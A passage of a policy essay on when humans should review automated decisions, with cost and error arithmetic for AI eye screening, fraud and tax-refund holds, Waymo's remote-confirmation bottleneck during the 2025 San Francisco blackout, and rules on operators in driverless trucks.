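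AI can still improve follow-up when humans remain involved in screening. At Stanford, the share of referred patients who attended a follow-up appointment within three months rose from 12% to 35.5% after the programme introduced AI. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* classifies that software as an aid to human graders. The period before AI included only 117 patients, and other changes between the two periods may have affected attendance.

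### When a second look saves money

A human check can also save patients' time and free up clinics when software would otherwise refer healthy people to specialists. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018) give an early and extreme example in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*. Their software flagged 17 of 193 Australian patients, and 15 of the 17 were false positives. A person who read those 17 patients' photographs could have spared 15 of them an unnecessary referral.

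Suppose that a person checks only the cases the software flags. The check saves money if

cost of a reading / cost of a specialist visit < share of flagged cases that the reader clears

In the Australian example, a reader who recognised all the false positives would have cleared 15 of the 17 positive results, or 88%. Checking positive results would then have saved money unless a reading cost nearly as much as a visit.

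Researchers at Stanford tested three ways of reading photographs from a primary care clinic: software alone, remote retina specialists alone, and a hybrid in which specialists checked only the photographs the software had flagged. They compared each with an in-person examination. The software found 95.5% of referable cases but correctly cleared only 60.3% of healthy patients. The specialists found 69.5% and cleared 96.9%. The hybrid found 95.5% and cleared 98.2%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 people with readable photographs, 100 of whom have referable disease.

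| Who reads | People with disease referred | Healthy people referred | Cases a specialist reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 96 | 357 | 0 |
| Specialists alone | 70 | 28 | 1,000 |
| Software, then specialists check what it flags | 96 | 16 | 453 |

The specialists clear 341 of the 453 flagged cases, or 75%. If a reading costs $10 and a visit costs $100, the checks cost about $4,500 and avoid about $34,100 in visits, a net saving of about $29,600. The checks also spare 341 healthy people a worrying referral.

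The hybrid probably performed better in this study than it would in routine use. The margins of error suggest that the study included only about 20 people with referable disease. Specialists missed 30% of the disease when reading alone, yet oddly they never wrongly cleared a case that the software had caught. The flag may have made them look harder, or the sample may have been too small for such a mistake to appear. If they had overturned the software's correct referrals as often as they missed disease on their own, the hybrid would have found only about 66 of the 100 people with disease, fewer than either the software or the specialists found alone.

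When software raises fewer false alarms, a human reader has less to correct. Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a system in Australian clinics that correctly cleared 96.1% of patients without referable disease. With the same 1,000 people, it would flag about 119, of whom 35 would be healthy. Even a perfect reader could clear only 30% of the flagged cases, and at the same prices the saving would shrink to about $2,300. The system detected 83.7% of patients with referable disease, and checking flagged cases would not help the 16 in every 100 it missed, because nobody would look at their photographs.

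Another reason to keep a person available is that the software can't read some photographs, and a cautious programme refers those patients too. At Stanford, the software could grade only about 63% of cases, and a specialist's second look raised the share to about 96%. If a programme referred everyone with unreadable photographs, the second look would cut those referrals from about 365 per 1,000 people to 44.

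Singapore uses a hybrid nationally, in which the SELENA+ software reads first and human graders check. In 2020, Xie, Nguyen and colleagues used a model to estimate that screening cost $77 per patient a year with human graders, $66 with software alone and $62 with the hybrid. The hybrid was cheapest because the graders stopped false positives before they reached a specialist. Most of its $15 saving came from having software do the first reading, since software alone saved $11. A modest fall in false positives, or a rise in graders' pay, could make software alone the cheapest option.

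The trial in Tanzania used the same software, SELENA+, but referred patients immediately, without a human check. Singapore has an established grading service, while around Kilimanjaro a reading meant taking a laptop to the hospital and waiting for weeks. The Singapore model compares costs and did not test how many patients drop out while waiting for a second reading.

That loss matters because, when a programme checks only flagged cases, the patients who need treatment must wait for someone to read their photographs, while those the software clears go home with an answer. In the Stanford example, the software correctly flags 96 people. If a wait of a few days reduced attendance as much as it did in Rwanda, about 11 fewer of them would reach a specialist. The programme would then save about $2,700 for each patient it lost, which is too little to justify the loss if the patient goes blind.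 A reader who answered within a few minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic, could stop the false referrals without causing that loss, but she would need plenty of spare capacity to answer so quickly.

In England's retinopathy screening programme, the amount of human grading that software could save depends heavily on the system used. The programme screens about 2.2 million people a year, and up to three human graders read each set of photographs. English researchers have evaluated an arrangement in which software would replace the first grader, and people would read everything it flagged and a random 10% of what it cleared. Eight commercial systems, tested on about 200,000 past screening visits, wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the people who had no visible retinopathy. Retinal Physician calculates that the best system would take about 1.7 million cases a year away from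 human graders and the worst only 572,000. It puts the potential saving at £8 million to £10 million a year.

For the most dangerous stage of the disease, the eight systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases, while the first human graders caught 96.4%. Human review would therefore mainly serve to stop false alarms. Some software is less accurate. In an earlier comparison on American veterans, seven systems caught between 51% and 86% of referable disease, and most did no better than human graders. A health service would need to know how accurate its chosen system was before it dropped human review.

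### Four ways to ration a doctor's attention

Tuberculosis screening has gone furthest towards removing the human reader. In 2021 the World Health Organization accepted that software could replace human readers of digital chest X-rays when programmes screen people aged 15 or over. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have very few radiologists, so requiring a human reading there can mean no screening at all, a loss of access that waiting lists don't show. A laboratory test normally follows a suspicious X-ray before treatment begins. It catches most of the false alarms that a second reader would otherwise have to catch, but it doesn't help people whose disease the software misses.

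England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service, was more tentative about DERM, software that assesses pictures of suspicious moles and other skin lesions. In 2025 it allowed health services to use the tool for a limited period while they collected more evidence. In early use, dermatologists gave a second reading to lesions that DERM had judged harmless. This is the reverse of the Stanford hybrid, since it checks for missed cancers and leaves the clinic to identify false alarms. The second reading is hard to give up because a missed melanoma can kill. But it takes time from the dermatologists whose workload the software is supposed to reduce, and most of the lesions they review will be harmless.

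In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women either to that arrangement or to one in which software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Only the highest-risk mammograms then went to two radiologists, and one radiologist read each of the others with the software's help. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which a screen may have missed, were no more common with the software (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76).

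A radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. The trial is strong evidence for dropping the second reader when the software rates the risk as low. It didn't test screening without a radiologist, so people who cite it as proof that AI can do a radiologist's job are claiming more than it showed.

Utah is trying a temporary review requirement. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can renew suitable prescriptions by itself. The delay from review therefore falls only on patients whose prescriptions come up early.

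Checking a batch of 250 renewals is enough to reveal a badly faulty system. If the software made a serious mistake in 2% of renewals, the doctors would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one, provided they recognised it. If it made one in 0.1% of renewals, they would have a 78% chance of seeing none. Even if the doctors found no serious mistakes in the batch, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Finding rarer mistakes would take continued random checks, like those English researchers have proposed for eye screening.

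## Blocking suspected fraud

A bank's software has to allow or stop a card payment within moments, because a shop can't keep a customer at the till while someone at the bank studies it. Nobody could approve every payment beforehand, so people usually look only at the ones the software has already blocked. What happens to the money by default while it waits for a person therefore matters most to the customer.

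If the bank lets a suspicious payment through and reviews it later, honest customers aren't delayed, but a thief gets the goods and someone has to cover the loss. If the bank blocks the payment until it has been reviewed, it prevents the theft, but honest customers whose payments were flagged by mistake also leave without their purchases and have to wait for the review.

A hold on a benefit or tax refund can leave a person without money for rent, whereas a blocked card payment leaves the money in the customer's account. Defenders of holds reply that an agency may never recover what it pays to a thief. The US Labor Department bans automated fraud findings, but an agency can still leave a claimant unpaid for weeks on suspicion, without making a finding.

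### Eleven honest customers for every thief

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 honest ones. That produces 900 true alerts and 9,990 false alerts a day, so only about one alert in 12 is fraud.

At ten minutes each, the 10,890 alerts take 1,815 hours to review. That is a full eight-hour day for 227 people, or for about 284 if the bank keeps them only 80% busy so that the queue stays short. If reviewers recognise every fraud, finding each one takes about two hours of work and, at $40 an hour, costs the bank about $80, far less than the loss if the average theft is $500.

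The reviewers' wages are easier to justify than the delay to the 9,990 honest customers, about 11 for every thief, whose payments stay blocked until a reviewer reaches them. Most people would probably accept a two-minute delay for the sake of security, but not a two-week one.

So many false alerts also make it hard for a reviewer to stay attentive, since she would be right 92% of the time if she released every flagged payment without looking.

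### California freezes a million claims

Ho and colleagues classify fraud detection as the first of three waves of AI in American benefit agencies. California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department, had good reason to want better fraud detection. LAist's *California Estimates 27 Percent Of Unemployment Payments May Have Been Fraudulent* reported the agency's estimate in early 2021. By then, the agency had paid out more than $114 billion since March 2020.

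In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) ran its claims through an algorithm, which flagged about a million as potentially fraudulent. The department suspended all of them without reviewing any, according to *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024), a critical history by the California Senate Republican Caucus, the state's minority party. Many people found on New Year's Eve that they had lost access to their benefits. To regain access, they had to prove their identity again, and the large number of people trying to do so caused further delay, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*.

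News reports at the time, including one by Insurance Journal (2021), put the number of suspended claims at 1.4 million. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises the state legislature, later put it at 1.1 million. It found that the agency had not notified workers beforehand, and that more than 600,000 people with legitimate claims missed weeks of payments before they were restored. At least 55% of the frozen claims were therefore legitimate, and the true share may be higher because some honest claimants probably never completed the check. At the state's ordinary average benefit of about $330 a week, the freeze would have withheld roughly $200 million a week from those 600,000 people.

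The algorithm still cut off people's income, though unlike Michigan's MiDAS it did not accuse anyone of fraud. When the agency estimated fraud in the state's regular unemployment programme, it included claims whose owners had not confirmed their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) objects that many of these people had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, while others may have given up after failing to send in their documents. The agency suspected $1.3 billion of fraud, but the office thought the true figure might be as low as $100 million.

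Fraud in the temporary federal programmes was far larger, at an estimated $18.7 billion, because they lacked the regular programme's basic safeguards. That is a strong argument for checking identity before the first payment, but a weaker one for suspending a million existing claims without warning, because more than half of the people affected could show they were entitled to the money.

### One letter about a frozen refund

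American tax refunds show how long a hold can last when the default is to keep the money. The IRS holds a refund if one of its filters suggests that someone other than the taxpayer filed the return. It used 76 such filters in the 2025 filing season, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. If the IRS can't clear the return from its own data, it writes to ask the taxpayer to prove her identity online, by phone, in person or by post.

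The auditors found that 52% of the returns the filters selected in 2024 were legitimate, compared with 55% in 2023 and an average of 59% over the five years before that. The filters stopped 2.4 million legitimate returns in 2024, about one in every 70 returns filed.

The IRS had not confirmed fraud in most of the other 48%. It selected 4.4 million returns in 2024 and by late December had confirmed identity theft in only 185,000 of them. It had neither confirmed theft nor found the return legitimate in about 1.8 million cases, presumably in most of them because nobody had answered the letter. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024) explains that when nobody answers, the IRS presumes that a thief filed the return, keeps the refund and takes no further action.

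Many honest taxpayers don't answer the IRS letter asking them to prove their identity, or answer very late. Of the tax year 2020 returns that the IRS archived for lack of a reply, 49,510 later turned out to be legitimate. Those taxpayers took 18 months on average to prove their identity. Many people in a related survey said they never received the letter, and since late 2020 the IRS has generally sent only one.

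The Taxpayer Advocate Service tested whether reminders would help. It identified more than 88,000 people whose refunds for 2020 were still frozen but whose other records suggested they were genuine. Their median income was under $7,500 and their median refund about $1,800, so a typical refund was worth about three months' income. The service wrote twice to nearly 4,000 of them, in December 2023 and about a month later, offering help with the identity check. Just over 7% then proved their identity, compared with 3.1% of those who received no letter.

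The letters were cheap and produced a large relative improvement, but more than nine in ten recipients still didn't complete the check. The letters came about three years late, and people who phoned for help heard a message that a reply might take four weeks. An earlier reminder might have worked better. The Taxpayer Advocate Service recommended a second letter after 30 to 60 days, but in June 2026 it reported that the IRS still did not contact taxpayers again after its first notice.

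The first letter asks for a reply within 30 days. In the 2023 filing season, taxpayers took an average of 52 days to prove their identity, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The IRS then took another 13 days on average to post the return, according to the watchdog's audit of 2023 and 2024. Together, these averages suggest a hold of about 65 days, of which faster IRS processing could shorten only the last 13.

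The latest figures come from the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and cover January to mid-April of each year.

| Identity-theft holds | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns selected | 2.3 million | 2.6 million |
| Released after the taxpayer proved her identity | 737,000 | 887,000 |
| Released without contacting the taxpayer | 24,000 | 269,000 |
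| Confirmed identity theft | 68,000 | 59,000 |
| Remainder, mostly undecided | about 1.5 million | about 1.4 million |

By mid-April 2026, the IRS had released about 44% of the returns it had selected that year and confirmed theft in about 2%. Taxpayers made 2.4 million calls to the phone line for these checks, and staff answered 19% of them.

About 1.1 million people received late refunds in the 2026 season for all reasons combined, after waiting an average of about five and a half weeks. That average leaves out people who were still waiting at the end of April.

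The IRS defends its filters by arguing that a missed theft harms an honest taxpayer more than a wrongful hold does. If a thief files first and the IRS accepts the return, the real taxpayer has to go through a separate programme for victims. Cases in that programme took an average of 600 days in the 2026 fiscal year up to April, and more than 500,000 people were waiting.

A rough comparison of waiting times gives the argument some support. If a wrongful hold lasts 65 days and a missed theft makes a victim wait 600 days, the filters reduce total waiting if they stop fewer than about nine legitimate returns for each theft. In 2024 they stopped 13 legitimate returns for each confirmed theft, but only 1.2 if every unresolved return was also a theft. Whether they reduced waiting therefore depends on how many of the people who never replied were thieves, which the IRS doesn't know. The filters also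 save money. The IRS estimates that it stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds in 2024 and in 2025 up to November.

Widening the filters may not be worthwhile, even if they are worth having overall. In 2024 the IRS changed its criteria for one type of return, unnamed in the published audit, and the number of returns selected rose from 78,000 to 263,000. The share of selected returns that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%, so about 62% of the additional returns were legitimate.

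### Up to three more days for British banks

An identity check doesn't help when the real customer is sending the money. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, perhaps by posing as her builder. A British bank that suspected this could warn the customer but generally had to make the payment if she insisted, as Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*. The payment was normally due by the end of the next business day.

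Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours beyond that deadline, according to Lessar and Baxter (2024). If a customer orders a transfer on Monday, the bank can wait until the end of Friday instead of Tuesday. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), by the end of the next business day the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need more time to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party, and it may not delay the payment longer than necessary.

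Here the delay gives a person time to do what software can't easily do, such as phone the customer and ask how she met the builder. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), stressed that banks may use the extra time but don't have to, so the number of delayed transfers might vary widely depending on how cautious each bank is. The Payments Association, an industry body, warned that delays to legitimate payments could do customers significant harm. For example, a buyer could lose a house if the deposit arrives three days late.

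Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the rule in the two years since it took effect. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the government's impact assessments, had rated the plan for monitoring and evaluation "weak" in *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It also suggested that the government discuss alternatives to the three extra days. The FCA (2024) acknowledged in its final guidance that many firms that commented on the draft had asked how the regulator would monitor and evaluate the change. A useful evaluation would count the payments banks delayed, how many of those were fraudulent and how many customers insisted on paying a criminal anyway.

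### Ways to end a hold

A deadline like the British one limits how long an honest customer can wait, but the organisation needs enough reviewers to meet it and a rule for any cases they don't reach in time. Suppose the bank with 10,890 alerts a day has only 1,000 hours of reviewers' time. They can check 6,000 alerts before the deadline, leaving 4,890 unchecked. If the reviewers choose cases at random, the unchecked alerts will include about 404 frauds and 4,486 legitimate payments. The bank can release them all and lose the money in the 404 frauds, or refuse them all, including the legitimate payments.

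Automatic release is better for honest people and gives the organisation a reason to hire enough reviewers. Reviewers can reduce the losses by checking the riskiest alerts first. But a thief can wait for the deadline, and an organised gang could file so many claims that reviewers would never get to most of them. This weakness is especially serious for tax refunds, because someone who has filed in another person's name has good reason to ignore the IRS's letter. Releasing refunds after 60 days of silence would pay many of the thieves the filters had caught.

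Releasing part of the money would limit that risk for benefits paid weekly. If California had paid one week's benefit at a deadline and kept checking claims, each thief would have gained about $330 at the ordinary average rate, while honest claimants would have had something to live on. The Legislative Analyst's Office has proposed something similar for a different problem. The state would calculate a worker's first payment from the wage records it already holds and correct the amount later if necessary.

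When only the customer's identity is in doubt, a check the customer can complete immediately is better than a deadline or automatic release. If 90% of the honest customers in the bank example confirmed their payment by answering a message on their phone, and no thief did, 8,991 false alerts would be cleared within minutes. Reviewers would be left with 1,899 alerts, nearly half of them fraud, and their work would fall from 1,815 hours to about 317.

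The check has to release the money promptly and be easy to complete. More than 600,000 Californians cleared themselves, but only after weeks without payment. At the IRS, a taxpayer who passes may still face other fraud filters, which can delay the refund again. IRS managers say most people who prove their identity do so online, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service points out that elderly and disabled people, and those with poor internet access, often struggle with digital services. A customer will also confirm a fraudulent payment if she believes the criminal is her builder.

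The IRS has made more progress with checks that require nothing from the taxpayer. It released 269,000 returns that way in the 2026 season, 11 times as many as a year earlier. Some people will still need to talk to an employee, and answering them quickly means paying staff who are sometimes idle. On the IRS's main account lines, employees spent as much as 34% of their time in the 2023 season waiting for calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service calculated that they could have closed more than 1.5 million other cases in those hours, and recommended moving some employees to paperwork. The IRS did so in 2026. The average hold time across all its lines rose from eight minutes to 14, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), although the IRS had not moved staff from the line for identity checks.

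## Driverless vehicles and the human operator

A driverless car that stops at a junction to wait for a person's answer delays everyone behind it, sometimes including an ambulance, whereas a bank that holds a suspicious payment mostly delays the customer. Because of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, received more requests for human confirmation than its staff could answer promptly. Most political argument about humans and driverless vehicles, however, concerns people who ride in them.

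### On board, in an office or at the regulator

An on-board operator watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. A remote agent sits in an office and responds when a car sends a query about a particular manoeuvre, such as crossing a junction. A regulator decides whether a company may run its vehicles at all, usually granting permission in stages. California, for example, has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody at the wheel and offering the service to the public.

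Only the remote agent reviews individual decisions before they take effect. The on-board operator lets the software act and tries to correct it in time, and a single permit covers millions of manoeuvres. Remote confirmation is a form of selective review, because the software requests it only when its confidence is low. But the car then remains stationary until someone responds, just as a benefit claim is held up under per-case review.

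### San Francisco loses its traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the reply. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

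The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published a few days later. So the software could usually handle a dark junction, with or without help. The company blamed a "concentrated spike" in requests, which makes a queue grow quickly even when its average load looks manageable.

Waymo at first cited trade secrets and refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, it disclosed in a filing that there had been 1,593 "stoppage events" in the area during those 11 hours. California counts a stoppage event when a car stops for two minutes or more and can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself; in the remaining cases, staff had to fetch the car.

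Waymo's figure of 1,593 must count stops rather than cars, because the company had only 829 cars in the area, and many of them must have stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority misread the figure in its account of a public hearing in March 2026, where it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. It also reported at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo's count includes cars held up by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary obstacles such as a crowded merge, so not every stop happened at a dark signal. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the stops were caused by the confirmation queue.

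No regulator had told Waymo to have people confirm these crossings. The company wrote that it had introduced the step "out of an abundance of caution" when it began operating, and was now adapting it to a larger fleet. The check caused little delay when a few cars met a few broken lights, but it became a bottleneck when hundreds of cars met them at once. Critics of review laws could fairly cite the blackout as evidence that a review step can cause delays in a surge, but not that a law caused the delay in this case.

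### An ambulance and a telephone on hold

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes what happened on the streets that same evening. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

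An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 pm firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city's message.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency crews between about 3 pm and 8 pm. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line. Emergency calls were therefore queuing at Waymo that evening as well as the cars' confirmation requests, so a firefighter trying to move a car that was stuck waiting for a response could also be left waiting.

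The confirmation queue doesn't explain everything in the city's account. At 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge in requests, the first fire crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units. The city received the most reports between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which stops cars from taking passengers but doesn't clear the ones already standing in the road.

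The city acknowledged that it could not separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut using its records, and that staff had been too busy to log every incident. The fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day, and nobody has shown how many of its delays driverless cars caused.

### Fewer questions, or more people to answer them

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It also had a system for marking an area as blacked out. Cars in a marked area have data identifying the blackout as the reason the signals are dark, and they send confirmation requests less often.

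This is a sensible way to shorten the queue, since one fact about the city replaces hundreds of separate questions. But it also removes human checks, and whether that makes the crossings less safe depends on how often remote agents told a car to wait, which Waymo hasn't published. If agents almost always agreed with the car, the confirmations delayed traffic for very little benefit.

The fix also suits only one kind of emergency. An earthquake could bring collapsed walls, closed streets and fleeing pedestrians as well as dark signals, and might cut the wireless links that agents use to answer cars' requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published at Stanford, the legal scholar Smith suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. The order in which agents answered mattered in San Francisco because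 some robotaxis were blocking others, and answering a blocked car achieves nothing until the car in front can move. Smith was speculating, but Waymo later told the city's supervisors that it had introduced a form of triage.

Smith also questioned what the car does while it waits for an answer. A car that asks for help from the middle of a lane holds up the street as well as its own passenger. Waymo could reduce the harm from slow answers without hiring anyone by having its cars pull over first, provided they could find somewhere safe to stop in heavy traffic.

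Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. About half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo has not disclosed how many were on duty during the blackout, and at the hearing in March it declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

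A rough calculation suggests that the total workload was not the problem. If all 7,000 crossings took place in the six hours before Waymo suspended the service, and each took one minute of an agent's time, there would have been about 19 requests a minute, enough to occupy 19 or 20 people. If Waymo had around 70 agents that day, they could have kept up unless the requests came in bunches, took much longer than a minute or competed with work from other cities. Cars caught in gridlock may also have sent many requests unrelated to traffic lights.

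Outsiders can't do much better than this, because companies keep the necessary data private. US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The office also found no federal standards for these workers' qualifications, location or response times.

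### "No" to a school bus

Remote agents can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal crash investigator, describes an example. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, though nobody was hurt.

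The software acted correctly until it asked a remote agent for help. Waymo told the senator's office a month later that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, but this one did not. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, although the senator's report treats the case partly as a reason to worry about overseas agents without American driving licences. Five other vehicles, apparently driven by people, also passed the bus while it was stopped, so the mistake was not unique to remote work.

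One wrong answer doesn't show how often remote agents are wrong. In a fleet that drives over four million miles a week, an agent who errs once in 10,000 answers might still be worth having if she prevents several dangerous manoeuvres in the same 10,000. Estimating these rates would require the number of requests, the agents' answers and a later judgement of which answers were right. Waymo has published none of these.

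### California's fight over a person in the truck

A law that requires an operator on board removes much of the commercial reason for automating a truck, because the company must pay a whole salary for each vehicle instead of the small fraction of one that a remote agent would cost.

California's legislature twice passed bills to require human operators in heavy driverless vehicles. Assembly Bill 316, in 2023, would have required a trained human safety operator in any driverless vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more on public roads, at least until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had reported to legislators on the technology's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that the DMV already had enough authority to regulate these trucks. He vetoed a similar measure, Assembly Bill 2286, in September 2024.

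After the vetoes, heavy trucks still could not run on Californian roads without a person on board, because the DMV's regulations excluded heavy vehicles from its driverless programme at the time. In April 2025 the department proposed to admit them in stages, starting with a person on board. The dispute was therefore largely about whether elected legislators or a safety regulator should decide when that person may leave the cab.

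Texas, by contrast, doesn't require an operator. Its Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, makes companies get state authorisation before they run vehicles commercially with nobody on board. The trucking company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston that spring. Within weeks it added a person the law didn't require, as Waymo did with its confirmations. Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, while maintaining that the system didn't need one.

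Some cities have wanted stricter rules than their states. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle. New York City's first permit for Waymo, in August 2025, allowed testing only with a trained specialist behind the wheel. In California the state issues the permits, so San Francisco has had to ask state regulators to require emergency planning from robotaxi companies. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law, has partly addressed this since July 2026 by requiring companies to direct their vehicles away from an emergency scene within two minutes of an official message.

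Most federal trucking rules predate driverless trucks. One requires the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles within ten minutes, a requirement that is hard to meet with nobody on board. In late 2024 the federal trucking regulator refused to exempt driverless trucks from this rule, but in October 2025 it gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let highly automated trucks cross state lines with nobody on board, regardless of state requirements.

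Supporters of on-board operators cite safety and jobs. A loaded truck can weigh 40 tonnes, needs a long distance to stop and can kill many people in one crash. A person in the cab can respond to a burst tyre, a police officer's gestures or a sensor covered in mud. Drivers' unions also want to protect their members' income. In Atlanta, a union of Uber and Lyft drivers argues that robotaxis have already lowered their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). After the San Francisco blackout, a Californian drivers' union demanded permit suspensions for dangerous incidents, and one driver told Axios that the state should cap self-driving cars at 5% of rideshare vehicles.

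The safety and employment arguments both support requiring a human operator, but they depend on different evidence. If the operator is there for safety, the requirement should end once trucks without one prove at least as safe. If she is there to preserve employment, better software strengthens the case for the requirement. A state could also protect drivers' incomes directly, through retraining or a levy on driverless miles, without employing anyone to monitor a truck for ten hours a day.

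### What happened with an operator on board

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with one safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 miles an hour, the car would travel more than 100 metres in that time. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. It did not predict a collision until just over a second before the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it wouldn't interfere with the test software.

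Vasquez was the remaining safeguard, and she had been looking at a video on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that seems to be working. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

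Watching a system that rarely fails is dull, and the operator gets no warning when she is needed. A remote agent at least receives a request when a car needs help. Uber could have made the operator's job safer with shorter shifts, a second crew member or a camera that detects when the operator looks away, all of which cost money. It is hard to say how much a state would achieve by requiring an operator without also requiring measures like these.

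Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Her case fits Green's warning about shifting blame onto the human overseer.

A single death can't show that on-board operators are useless. They may prevent many crashes without making the news, and a test vehicle from 2018 drove far worse than its successors. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, counted 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police between 2021 and 2024. The cars had no staff on board in 64 of them and were supervised in the other 25. We can't tell from these counts which arrangement was safer without knowing how many miles the cars drove under supervision.

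### RAND's price for waiting

People who oppose strict rules for driverless vehicles often cite *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The report uses a model to compare letting the public use driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, measured by road deaths, with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

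The model in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* adds up deaths year by year under each policy. The total depends on when the cars reach each threshold, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve. Nobody knew any of these, so Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Putting cars on the road sooner also lets them improve sooner, because developers learn from experience.

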